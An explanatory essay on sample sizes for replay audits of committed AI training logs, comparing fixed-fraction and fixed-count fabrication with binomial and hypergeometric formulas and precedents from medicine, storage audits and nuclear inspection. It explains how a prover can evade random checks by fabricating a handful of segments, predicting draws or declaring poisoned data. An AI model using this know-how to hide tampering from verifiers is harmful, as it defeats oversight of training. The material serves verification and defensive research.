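# How many training segments to replay: sample sizes for catching fabrication in a committed training log

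## Training logs, segments and the quantities in the calculation

Training verification means checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. It is needed when one party trains a model and another has to rely on the result. For example, a client may pay a cloud company to adapt a language model to the client's data, and *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents an audit for that case. Governments may also one day agree to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) expects that states will hesitate to hold back their own projects unless they can check that others do the same. In both settings, the prover trains the model and reports on it, and the verifier checks the report.

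The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that takes as much computing as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that a government working this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers together. The verifier needs less computing if the prover keeps a log of the run and the verifier recomputes a random sample of it. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, described such a scheme at Germany's federal office for information security. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a similar one for proving who had trained a model, and most later work builds on theirs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the idea to treaties, with an outside party re-running small pieces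 of a declared run using far less computing than the run itself took.

### From training steps to segments

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step the computer takes a batch of examples from the training data, measures the model's average error on that batch, works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. In its simplest form the rule is

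W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L

where W_i stands for the weights after step i, L for the average error on the batch, ∇L for its gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Large runs use a more elaborate rule, an optimizer, which also keeps running averages of past gradients.

Each step needs only the state left by the previous step, so anyone who has the state after step 5,000 can recompute step 5,001 without repeating the first 5,000. A checkpoint is a saved copy of that state. Besides the weights, Xia and colleagues store the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counter, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data. If one of these is missing, a replay can drift away from the original run even if it starts from the right weights.

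A segment consists of the training steps between two neighbouring checkpoints, and it is the unit that the verifier draws and replays. For example, the company Gensyn trained a small language model so that outsiders could check it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run had 80,957 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about 810 segments. For most of the run, a step took 28 seconds on 48 graphics chips, so a segment took the cluster about three quarters of an hour.

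The calculations use an invented log of similar size. The prover trains for 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The starting state is checkpoint 0, so the log has 1,001 checkpoints and 1,000 segments, and segment 417 runs from checkpoint 416 to checkpoint 417. All segments take the same amount of computing, so replaying ten takes one per cent of the computing used for the full run.

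### How the prover commits to the log

A log is of little use if the prover can edit it after learning which segments the verifier wants to see. Cryptographic hashing prevents this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Any change to the file changes the string, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same string.

The prover hashes each checkpoint together with the list of batches for the steps that follow it. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single string, the root hash, remains. For 1,001 checkpoints this takes ten rounds. The structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and in Berghoff's version it also covers the training data and the description of the training procedure. Once the prover signs or publishes the root hash, the log is a committed log. When the verifier later asks for checkpoint 417, the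 prover hands over the file and ten other hashes from the tree. The verifier recomputes the path up to the root, and if the result matches the root hash, the file is the one the prover committed to.

Hashing commits a prover to a training log but doesn't show that the log is true, since the prover can hash invented checkpoints as easily as real ones. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, simulated a forger who trained for only part of the run and entered the last genuine checkpoint again for every skipped step. Such a log passes the hash check, and only recomputation exposes the forgery.

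### Replaying one segment

Replay of segment 417 goes as follows:

1. After the prover has committed to the log, a random draw selects the segment.
2. The prover hands over checkpoints 416 and 417 and the order of the batches between them. The verifier checks all of this against the root hash.
3. The verifier loads checkpoint 416 and runs the 100 steps with the declared data and code.
4. The verifier compares its own result with checkpoint 417.

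The comparison needs some care, because two computers rarely get exactly the same result from a long calculation. Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 101. Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of parallel parts and combine them in an order that varies with the hardware, so an honest prover's checkpoint will usually differ slightly from the verifier's result.

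Donaghy and colleagues removed the difference by imposing one order of operations on all hardware, so that a replay must match bit for bit. Their training ran about five times slower than with standard software. The alternative is to accept small differences up to a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error of a replay as

error = (distance from recomputed end to recorded end) ÷ (distance from start to recomputed end)

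If 100 steps move the weights by a distance of 2, and the recomputed end lies 0.002 away from the recorded one, the error is 0.002/2 = 0.001. A forger who skips the segment and records its starting checkpoint again as its end has an error of exactly 1. The verifier replays segments of an honest run of its own and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error found there, subject to a small minimum. No tolerance in the experiments exceeded 0.84, so copied checkpoints always failed. Widening the tolerance lets more fakes through but fails fewer honest segments.

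A fabricated segment is one whose recorded end is not what its declared start, data and code produce. This definition applies to each segment separately. Suppose the prover puts doctored weights into checkpoint 417 and trains honestly from there. Segment 417 is fabricated, but segments 418 to 1,000 all replay correctly because each follows from the checkpoint before it. The log then contains one fabricated segment, however much the final model has changed. Xia and colleagues also point out that a corrupted state can spread through the rest of a run without making any later step wrong.

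### The quantities and the basic rule

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of segments in the log | 1,000 |
| D | number of fabricated segments | for example 100 |
| f | fabricated fraction, D/N | then 10% |
| n | number of segments drawn for replay | the verifier's choice |
| β | miss probability: the chance that no replay exposes a fake | depends on n and D |

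The detection probability is 1 − β. Under the basic rule, the verifier rejects the log if any replay fails. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to payment, so the prover is paid only if every sampled segment passes.

Under the basic rule, a fabricated log passes only if every segment drawn is honest. If 100 of 1,000 segments are fabricated, a single replay misses the fabrication with probability 90%, and each further replay lowers the probability of missing it. Two standard formulas give this probability, β, for any number of replays n, one for draws that can repeat a segment and one for draws that can't.

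Before calculating n from the length of the log, the verifier must decide how much fabrication is worth catching, which fixes D or f, and how likely it wants to be to catch it, which fixes β. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) follows the same order in a related calculation. It sets the size of a forbidden training run and a detection probability of 90%, then computes how many AI chips an inspector must examine to find at least one that took part in the run. For a prover with 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, takes about 24,300 inspections a year. Catching a run the size of Google's later PaLM model, about eight times larger, takes about 2,980 at the same detection probability.

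### Four assumptions behind the simple formulas

1. The prover fixes the whole log before the draw. Nguyen and colleagues describe what happens otherwise. If the prover commits one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time and sees the draws for each epoch as it goes, it knows when the last draw has come up and can fabricate everything after that without risk.
2. The draw is uniform, meaning that every segment has the same chance of selection, and the prover cannot predict it. Berghoff warns that a prover who knows the selection in advance can hide changes elsewhere with no danger of exposure. Nguyen and colleagues propose to take the randomness from an event after the commitment, such as the next block of a blockchain. Xia and colleagues propose a public service that issues fresh random numbers at set times, and add that the prover must not be able to choose among several commitments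 after seeing the numbers. With a miss probability of 5%, a prover free to try again would need about twenty attempts on average to get a harmless draw.
3. A fabricated segment always fails when the verifier replays it. The chance that it does so is the replay sensitivity, q, and the simple formulas set q = 1.
4. An honest segment always passes. A failure by an honest segment, for example through rounding differences, is a false alarm. A verifier who expects false alarms may tolerate a few failed replays before rejecting the log; the number tolerated is the acceptance number, c, and the basic rule sets c = 0.

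Good procedure can ensure that the commitment and the draw meet their conditions. Whether replay behaves as the formulas require has to be tested, and it depends on the tolerance and the forger's skill.

### What a clean sample does not prove

A detection probability of 95% means that if the prover fabricated a given amount of the log, 95 out of 100 random draws would expose it. The probability that a log is honest after passing inspection also depends on how likely fabrication was beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

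Take 1,000 provers, each with a log of 1,000 segments. Half of them are honest, and the other half have each fabricated 100 segments. The verifier replays 29 segments of every log, so a fabricated log passes with a probability of just under 5%, rounded to 5% here. All 500 honest logs pass, and so do 25 of the fabricated ones, so about 95% of the logs that pass are honest. This matches the 95% detection probability only because half the provers cheat. With the same number of replays and the same detection probability, if 900 of the 1,000 provers cheat, 100 honest logs and 45 fabricated ones pass, and a log that passes has only a 69% chance of being honest. If 10 cheat, that chance is above 99.9%.

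The gap is wider when provers fabricate less than the verifier planned for. Suppose 800 provers are honest, 100 fabricate 100 segments each, and 100 fabricate one segment each. About 5 of the heavy fabricators pass. About 97 of those with one fake pass, because 29 replays have only a 2.9% chance of hitting one segment in 1,000. Of the roughly 902 clean results, 800, or 89%, are from honest provers. Heavy fabrication is now very unlikely among them, but the share of provers with a single fake has risen from 10% before the inspection to nearly 11% after it.

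A true log shows only that the prover trained as it declared. Berghoff stresses that his procedure does not test the data themselves, so a prover who declares poisoned data and trains on them will pass every replay.

### Two answers in circulation

The number of segments to replay depends on how much fabrication is assumed. If a fixed share of the log is fabricated, a few dozen or a few hundred replays are enough, however long the run is. But a cheat may need to fabricate only a few segments, and then the number of replays must grow with the length of the run. Nguyen and colleagues cover both cases. They calculate that 29 replays catch a run with 10% of its segments fabricated at least 95% of the time, and they warn that their ten replays would have caught a single tampered segment with a probability of only 1.5% to 12%, depending on the length of the run.

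## The view that a small fixed number of replays is enough

The view that a small fixed number of replays is enough rests on a calculation by Nguyen and colleagues. They arrived at 29 replays for 10% fabrication, and that number suffices for a run of any length. The argument only requires multiplying probabilities, and doctors and computer scientists used the same arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI training.

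### The miss probability, one draw at a time

Suppose the prover fabricated 10% of the segments, and the verifier draws one segment at random. With probability 0.9, the segment is honest and its replay passes. If the verifier draws again from the whole log, the second segment is also honest with probability 0.9. Both are honest with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and three in a row with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

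In general, a draw from a log with fabricated fraction f lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − f. Under the basic rule, a fabricated log passes only if all n draws land on honest segments, which happens with probability

β = (1 − f)^n

Under the binomial formula, each replay multiplies the probability of missing the fabrication by 1 − f, where f is the fraction of segments that are fabricated. If 10% are fabricated, that probability falls to 34.9% after 10 replays, 12.2% after 20 and 4.7% after 29.

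The binomial formula allows the verifier to draw the same segment twice, which would waste a replay. If the verifier never repeats a segment, a miss is slightly less likely, so the sample size from the formula is still large enough.

### From a target to a sample size

A verifier usually starts at the other end, with a fraction f worth catching and a miss probability β that it can accept. It then needs the smallest n for which

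(1 − f)^n ≤ β

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − f) ≤ ln β. Since 1 − f is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − f)

For f = 10% and β = 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.1054 = 28.43. With 28 replays the miss probability is 5.23%, which is above the target, and with 29 it is 4.71%, so the verifier needs 29. The verifier always has to round a fractional result up, even when it is only just above a whole number. For f = 1% the division gives 298.07, and the verifier needs 299 replays.

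| Fabricated fraction f | Replays for 95% detection | Replays for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Each entry is the smallest sample that reaches the target if exactly the fraction on the left is fabricated. If the prover fabricated more, the same sample is more likely to detect it. For example, if half the log is fabricated, 29 replays miss it about twice in a billion draws.

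### Why the length of the log drops out

The formula for n does not include N because the number of segments affects a single draw only through the fabricated share, f = D/N. If a log becomes a thousand times longer and the prover fabricates the same share of it, a random draw is just as likely to find a fake.

The table below applies this to a prover who fabricates 1% of the log and a verifier who wants 95% detection.

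| Segments in the log (N) | Fabricated segments (D) | Replays needed | Share of the run replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 299 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 299 | 0.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 299 | 0.003% |

The view appeals to anyone who has to inspect very large training runs mainly because of how checking scales. If segments stay the same size, the verifier's compute stays constant as the prover's grows, so checking takes a shrinking share of the total.

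The advantage is smaller for short logs, because a fixed number of replays is a larger share of the run. For the run of about 810 segments that Gensyn published, replaying 29 segments would take the original cluster a little under a day, or 3.6% of the run, and replaying 299 would take more than a third of the run. In the invented log of 1,000 segments, the 2,995 replays for f = 0.1% exceed the number of segments, so a verifier who wanted that much assurance would replay everything.

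### Two shortcuts: 3/f and 4.6/f

For small f, the logarithm of 1 − f is very close to −f. The logarithm of 0.99, for instance, is −0.01005. The binomial formula then becomes

β ≈ e^(−fn)

where e is about 2.718. Since e^(−3) is 0.0498, the miss probability drops just below 5% when fn reaches 3, and the verifier needs about n = 3/f replays. For 99% detection, e^(−4.6) is almost exactly 0.01, which gives n = 4.6/f.

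The product fn is the average number of fabricated segments in a sample of n. A verifier who wants a 95% chance of detecting fabrication should draw enough segments to include three fabricated ones on average, because such a sample contains none about one time in twenty.

The shortcuts are close to the exact values. For f = 10% and f = 1%, 3/f gives 30 and 300 replays, each one more than necessary. It never gives too few, because 1 − f is less than e^(−f), so the true miss probability is lower than the approximation. The second shortcut, 4.6/f, rounds 4.605 down, so it falls slightly short at very small fractions. For f = 0.1%, it gives 4,600 replays instead of 4,603.

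For any target miss probability β, the number of replays needed is n ≈ ln(1/β)/f. Because n grows with the logarithm of 1/β, extra confidence takes relatively few extra replays. Going from 95% to 99% detection cuts the miss probability to a fifth and takes about 50% more replays. Each further tenfold cut in the miss probability adds about 2.3/f replays. With f = 1% that is about 230, so 688 replays give 99.9% detection and 1,375 reduce the miss probability to one in a million.

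For a given confidence, the number of replays needed is roughly inversely proportional to the fabricated fraction f, so halving f doubles the replays, and dividing it by ten takes ten times as many. This is because each replay multiplies the probability of missing the fabrication by 1 − f, which cuts it by a tenth when f = 10% but by only a thousandth when f = 0.1%. With 460 replays, a verifier can catch 1% fabrication with 99% probability or 0.65% fabrication with 95% probability, so lowering the confidence to 95% reduces the detectable fraction by only about a third.

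### The rule of three in medicine

Medical statisticians use the same equation the other way round. They know the number of patients n, none of whom had a certain complication, and they want to know how common the complication could still be. Setting (1 − f)^n = 0.05 and solving for f gives the largest risk that is compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence. For a general β, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small clinical trials, gives the exact solution:

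f = 1 − β^(1/n)

For β = 5% and more than about 30 patients, this is close to 3/n, an approximation doctors call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the rule's origin is unknown, but it was in the medical literature by 1975. Regulatory guidance recommends that drug companies use it to estimate the frequency of side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale.

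Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who were then reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. They collected well-known series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, these results were compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12%. The rule also works tolerably for small samples. With 20 patients it gives a limit of 15%, and the exact limit is 14%.

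After 100 replays without a failure, a verifier can rule out a fabricated fraction above about 3% at 95% confidence. Ten clean replays only rule out fractions above 26%. These limits don't depend on the length of the log, so in a log of ten million segments, 100 clean replays can't rule out about 300,000 fabricated segments.

Checking data held by an untrusted company is a closer precedent than studying surgical complications. A prover who knows how many segments the verifier will replay can use that number to decide how much to fabricate, whereas the rate of surgical complications does not depend on how many patients are studied.

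### The precedent in cloud storage

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, asked how the owner of a large file can check that a storage company still has it without downloading it again. The company may want to hide that it lost part of the file, or it may have deleted data that nobody reads so it could sell the space again.

In their scheme, the owner divides the file into blocks and computes a short cryptographic tag for each block before uploading everything. Later the owner picks some blocks at random, and the company has to compute a small proof from those blocks and their tags. The owner checks the proof with a key and a small amount of stored information. If one of the chosen blocks is missing or damaged, the company cannot produce a valid proof. A file block corresponds to a training segment, a damaged block to a fabricated segment,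 and the proof to a replay.

The longer journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives a worked example. If the company has damaged 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, asking for 460 random blocks exposes the damage with a probability above 99%. The binomial formula gives 459. The journal version also states that, for a given damaged fraction, the owner needs a constant number of blocks, however many the file has. Checking a 64-megabyte file took 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without.

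*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this method to computation instead of stored data. It describes a system for clients who pay a company to adapt a proprietary model. The company divides the training into cells, each covering a few layers of the network and a few training steps, and the client recomputes a random selection of them. If the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 cells, checking ten exposes it about 65% of the time. The paper concludes that a small random sample is enough to catch a company that makes fewer passes over the data than the client paid for.

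The arithmetic supports that conclusion. Suppose the client pays for ten passes and the company runs eight and invents the rest. Then 20% of the log is fabricated, and 14 replays expose it with 95% probability. The company could fabricate less, but then it would also save less. If it gains nothing when caught, its average saving is the share it skips, f, times the chance that n replays all miss the fabrication, (1 − f)^n. With 29 replays, it saves most by skipping one segment in 30, for an average saving of about 1.2% of the cost of the run. With 299 replays, the best average saving is about 0.12%. Any penalty for being caught would lower these averages further.

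### The argument applied to AI agreements

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues for sampling in a harder setting, an agreement between rival states. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper proposes devices that record cryptographic hashes of the data entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier later picks some of the records at random. The prover and verifier then each recompute the work behind those records on their own computers, since neither trusts the other's, and a result counts only if the computers agree.

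States can attack such a system with very large resources, and one might expect the verifier to need perfect security everywhere. Cankaya disagrees, because a state that breaks an agreement usually wants to look as if it is keeping it. An openly hostile attacker can try as often as it likes and loses little when an attempt fails. A covert cheat has to stay hidden every time, and random sampling only has to catch it once. Cankaya takes the idea from two cryptographers, Aumann and Lindell, in whose model a covert party does not cheat if

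probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If this holds, the verifier may need far fewer replays than the table suggests. Suppose the loss from being caught is ten times the gain from cheating. Then any detection probability above 10% is enough to deter cheating, and for f = 1% the verifier reaches that with 11 replays instead of 299. But to set this threshold, the verifier has to know the prover's gains and losses. A government that expects a lasting military advantage from a secret model may accept a high risk of discovery, so a verifier dealing with one has good reason to keep to 95% or 99%. Cankaya also warns that deterrence is weaker if a cheating prover can pass off a failed check as a technical fault.

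The working paper's appendix gives the detection probability as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the flawed share and n is the number of checks. It states that the computing needed to reach a given confidence does not grow with the amount of computing under inspection. A thousand clean checks rule out a flawed share above 0.30% at 95% confidence, and 10,000 rule out a share above 0.030%. Cankaya concludes that verification becomes useful once the verifier can run hundreds to thousands of checks in each inspection period.

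Cankaya's main example is a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. He assumes that the verifier demands a cryptographic proof for each sampled answer, which takes one chip about 13 minutes. With 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, the prover can deliver about 11,000 proofs a day. If they are all valid, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of the answers broke the rules, after checking only one request in 1.6 million. For a model a hundred times larger, he estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation, but the same number of proofs would give the same assurance.

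The example shows that sampling can establish a lot but still leaves room for many stray requests, since 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly five million. Five million stray requests a day may not matter much in an agreement about the general use of a fleet, but a similar share could be serious in a training log if it fell on important segments.

Cankaya also recommends recording the work in small units, since they take less computing to replay. In the invented run of 100,000 steps, a checkpoint every 10 steps instead of every 100 would give 10,000 segments. The 299 replays would then take 3% of the run's computing instead of 30%, but ten times as many checkpoints would have to be stored. This reduces the verifier's computing if the prover skips a given share of the steps, but not if the prover alters a single step. That step now affects one segment in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, so the verifier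 needs about ten times as many replays to find it.

Nguyen and colleagues, who use the same formula for scientific work, report that 29 replays take one to four seconds for their small models. In their experiments, fabricated runs passed at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

### The condition: a fixed fraction of the log

The number of replays needed stays the same as the log grows only if the prover has to fabricate a fixed fraction of it. Suppose ten fabricated segments are enough for the prover's purpose, however long the run is. In a log of 1,000 segments, they make up 1%, and 299 replays find at least one of them with 95% probability. In a log of 10,000 segments, they make up 0.1%, and 299 replays find at least one with only 26% probability.

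The condition holds for a prover who wants to save computing, because the computing saved is a share of the run, but it may not hold for a prover with other motives. *Trusting What You Cannot See* notes that an attacker facing random checks does best to tamper with as few cells as possible.

Ateniese and colleagues had the same problem, since one damaged block can make an encrypted file unreadable and a sample of 460 blocks would almost certainly miss it. In their scheme, the owner adds spare blocks from an error-correcting code before uploading, for example 8 for every 100, so that any 100 of the 108 are enough to restore the whole group. The owner also hides which blocks belong together. To destroy any data, the company would have to damage nine blocks of the same group without knowing which they are. It can hardly do so without damaging a noticeable share of the file, which random sampling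 detects easily.

A training log has no such protection. One fabricated segment changes every checkpoint after it, and no one can restore the correct weights from the honest segments without recomputing them.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows how large the sample can get when the altered fraction is not fixed. It deals with compressed copies of language models, where a verifier can check for alterations by recomputing parts of the copy from the original. Its formula for a sufficient sample, (N/m) · ln(1/δ), is the 3/f shortcut in other symbols, with m altered units out of N and a miss probability of δ. In its example, 100 of the copy's roughly 27 million units are altered, and the formula gives a sample of about 810,000 units for 95% detection.

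## The view that the number must grow with the run, because a few fakes may be enough

The opposing view starts from the number of fabricated segments, D, instead of the fraction f. A prover who wants to slip one forbidden change into a model may need ten fabricated segments, or only one, and may need no more in a run of a hundred million steps than in a run of a hundred thousand. It is unsettled whether a cheat could gain anything from so few. But if D stays the same while the log grows, each replay is less likely to hit a fake, so the number of replays has to grow in proportion to the log to keep the same chance of catching one.

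The binomial formula allows repeated draws, so it fits poorly when only a few segments are fake. A few hundred draws from a very long log rarely include a repeat, but a verifier looking for ten fakes may have to draw a quarter of the log, and repeats then waste a noticeable part of the work. The exact calculation assumes that the verifier draws without replacement.

### Counting the samples

A verifier who replays five segments of a ten-segment log can draw 252 different sets, a number written C(10, 5) and read "ten choose five". If three of the ten segments are fabricated, a sample misses the fabrication only if all five of its segments come from the seven honest ones, which is true of C(7, 5) = 21 sets. A uniform draw gives every set the same chance, so the miss probability is 21/252, or 8.3%. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024), a mathematical paper on this kind of sampling,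 uses the same numbers for a survey of five out of ten customers, seven of whom would answer yes. The binomial formula gives 0.7⁵ = 16.8%, about twice as much.

The argument holds for any log. Out of C(N, n) possible samples, C(N − D, n) contain only honest segments, so

β = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric formula. Its results are closer to those of the binomial formula when the verifier draws a smaller share of the log. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the run had 83 segments, the forger had fabricated a tenth of it and the verifier replayed ten. The binomial formula gives a miss probability of 35%, and the exact hypergeometric formula gives 30%.

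A second form of the formula is more useful when D is small. In factorials (N! stands for N × (N − 1) × … × 1) the first form is

β = (N − D)! · (N − n)! / (N! · (N − D − n)!)

Dividing N! by (N − D)! leaves the D numbers from N down to N − D + 1. Dividing (N − n)! by (N − D − n)! leaves the D numbers from N − n down to N − n − D + 1. Pairing them in order gives D fractions of the form (N − n − j)/(N − j), which equals 1 − n/(N − j), and so

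β = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1))

This is the product of 1 − n/(N − j) for j = 0 to D − 1, one factor for each fake. Suppose the verifier has chosen its n segments in secret, and the prover then places its fakes one at a time. The first fake lands outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, N − 1 places remain, n of them in the sample, so the second also lands outside with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on. For the log of ten segments, this gives 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 8.3%, as before.

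### A single fake

If the prover fabricates one segment, only the first factor remains, so the verifier misses the fake with probability 1 − n/N and catches it with probability n/N. For a 95% chance of catching it, the verifier has to replay 95% of the log. That is 950 segments of the invented log, and about 770 of the roughly 810 segments in the run Gensyn published.

If a log of N segments contains a single fake, each replay adds 1/N to the probability of catching it, so a verifier who wants a 99% chance has to replay 99% of the log. Replaying 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching fabrication when 10% of the segments are fake, but only about a three-in-a-million chance of catching a single fake among ten million segments.

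*Trusting What You Cannot See* gives detection probabilities for a case of this kind, in which the provider alters 10% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, at a single training step. With cells four layers thick, the alteration touches only one cell, so a client who recomputes half of all cells catches it half the time. If the provider instead skipped a quarter of the training steps, it would have to falsify cells throughout the log, and a client who recomputed only 5% of the cells would catch it 87% of the time.

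Each further fake gives the verifier another chance. As long as D is small compared with N, all the factors are close to 1 − n/N, and the miss probability is roughly

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

The chance of catching at least one fake depends on the share of the log that the verifier replays and on the number of fakes, and hardly at all on the length of the log. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) calculate that an auditor who inspects a random tenth of a private dataset has a chance above 99% of hitting at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of hitting a single bad item. They conclude that a random audit is weak against a handful of bad items. The calculation is much the same for nuclear warheads in orbit. According to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), if inspectors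 recognise every warhead they examine, the chance that they find none is about the uninspected share raised to the power of the number of warheads.

A prover who understands this will fabricate as few segments as its purpose allows, and an inspector has to plan for that, as nuclear inspectors do. The manual of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (1982), assumes that someone diverting uranium will falsify the smallest number of containers that yields the amount wanted. In one example, a plant stores 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms. The diverter needs to empty only 75 containers, so the inspectors have to check 470 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the plant had twice as many containers, the diverter would still need to empty only 75, but the inspectors would have to check 940.

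### From a number of fakes to a sample size

A verifier who has chosen D and β needs the smallest n that brings the miss probability down to β. The exact formula cannot be solved for n directly. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* uses a computer to try one sample size after another until the miss probability is low enough. A good approximation takes three steps.

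1. The denominators in the product run from N down to N − D + 1, and their average is N − (D − 1)/2. Putting the average in place of each of them makes all D factors equal, so β ≈ (1 − n/(N − (D − 1)/2))^D.
2. Taking the D-th root of both sides gives β^(1/D) ≈ 1 − n/(N − (D − 1)/2).
3. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) · (N − (D − 1)/2)

The IAEA manual gives its inspectors the same formula for cases where the number of falsified items is not small compared with the stock. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, later tested the agency's approximate sample sizes against the exact calculation and found them at most three items too large in all cases that matter for nuclear inspections.

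For ten fakes in a log of 10,000 segments and a miss probability of 5%, β^(1/D) is 0.05^(1/10) = 0.7411. The formula gives 0.2589 × 9,995.5 = 2,587.5, so the verifier needs 2,588 replays. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of fakes in the same log, and its last column gives the binomial formula's result.

| Fabricated segments (D) | Replays for 95% detection | Share of the log replayed | Draws by the binomial formula |
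|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 2 | 7,764 | 78% | 14,978 |
| 10 | 2,588 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 100 | 294 | 2.9% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.3% | 29 |

The two formulas agree for a hundred fakes or more. For one or two fakes, the binomial formula gives more draws than the log has segments, because it assumes the verifier can draw the same segment more than once, so many draws repeat earlier ones.

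The table also works with D and n exchanged, since swapping them leaves the factorial formula unchanged. For example, 29 replays find at least one of 1,000 fakes with 95% probability, and 1,000 replays find at least one of 29 fakes with the same probability. With ten replays, a verifier has a 95% chance of finding a fake only if the log contains at least 2,588 of them.

In the lower rows, the product of the first two columns is close to 30,000, or three times the length of the log. This follows from the approximation. For β = 5%, β^(1/D) equals e^(−3/D) almost exactly, and once D is more than about ten this is close to 1 − 3/D. If D is also small compared with N, the formula reduces to n ≈ 3N/D, or

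n × D ≈ 3N

The rule is the 3/f shortcut with f written as D/N, so doubling the length of the log doubles the number of replays needed if the number of fakes stays the same.

The rule fails when the verifier has to replay a large share of the log. For ten fakes, n × D is about 2.6N, and for a single fake it is 0.95N. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, found a simple correction. He starts with the number of draws needed with replacement, which is about 3N/D, and asks how many different items such a sample contains on average. The answer is

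n ≈ N · (1 − e^(−3/D))

and the auditor draws that many without replacement. In the log of 10,000 segments, 30,000 draws with replacement would reach about 9,502 different segments, which is nearly the 9,500 needed for a single fake. For the other rows of the table, Rivest's estimate is at most five replays too high. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, developed a similar bound for election audits, where the auditors also want to know whether a set contains more than some number of bad items.

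### The same formula for logs of different lengths

The hypergeometric formula covers both views, and its answer depends on what stays constant as the log grows. The next table shows the number of replays needed for 95% detection.

| Segments in the log (N) | 1 fake | 10 fakes | 1% of the segments fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 258 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 2,588 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 25,886 | 298 |
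| 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 258,865 | 299 |

If the fraction of fabricated segments is fixed, the number of replays rises a little as the run grows, then levels off at the binomial value. Wendelberger tabulates the same pattern for inventories in which 3% of the items are defective. An inspector has to check 63 items out of 100, and 99 out of 15,000. Wendelberger confirmed that the number is still 99 for 10 million.

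If the number of fakes stays fixed as the log grows, a verifier who wants a 95% chance of catching at least one always has to replay about the same share of the log, 26% for ten fakes and 95% for one. The verifier's work then grows as fast as the prover's, and random sampling loses its main advantage. With 299 replays in a log of a million segments, the verifier would catch at least one of ten fakes only 0.3% of the time.

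### Berghoff's example

Berghoff worked this out for neural networks in 2020. He was worried about poisoning, in which an attacker trains the network on specially prepared data so that it later misbehaves. His verifier replays the square root of the number of segments, which he calls transitions. For a log of 2,500 transitions, that is 50 replays. If the attacker has manipulated five transitions, the miss probability is

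(1 − 50/2,500) × (1 − 50/2,499) × … × (1 − 50/2,496) ≈ 0.904

so the manipulation goes unnoticed about 90.4% of the time. For a 95% chance of noticing it, the verifier would need 1,126 replays, or 45% of the log.

The square-root rule makes the number of replays grow with the run, but too slowly to keep up the chance of catching a fixed number of fakes. It gives 50 replays for a log of 2,500 transitions and 1,000 for a log of a million. The replayed share falls from 2% to 0.1%, so the chance of catching at least one of five manipulated transitions falls from 9.6% to 0.5%. An attacker could manipulate 100 transitions in the longer log and still have a 90% chance of escaping detection.

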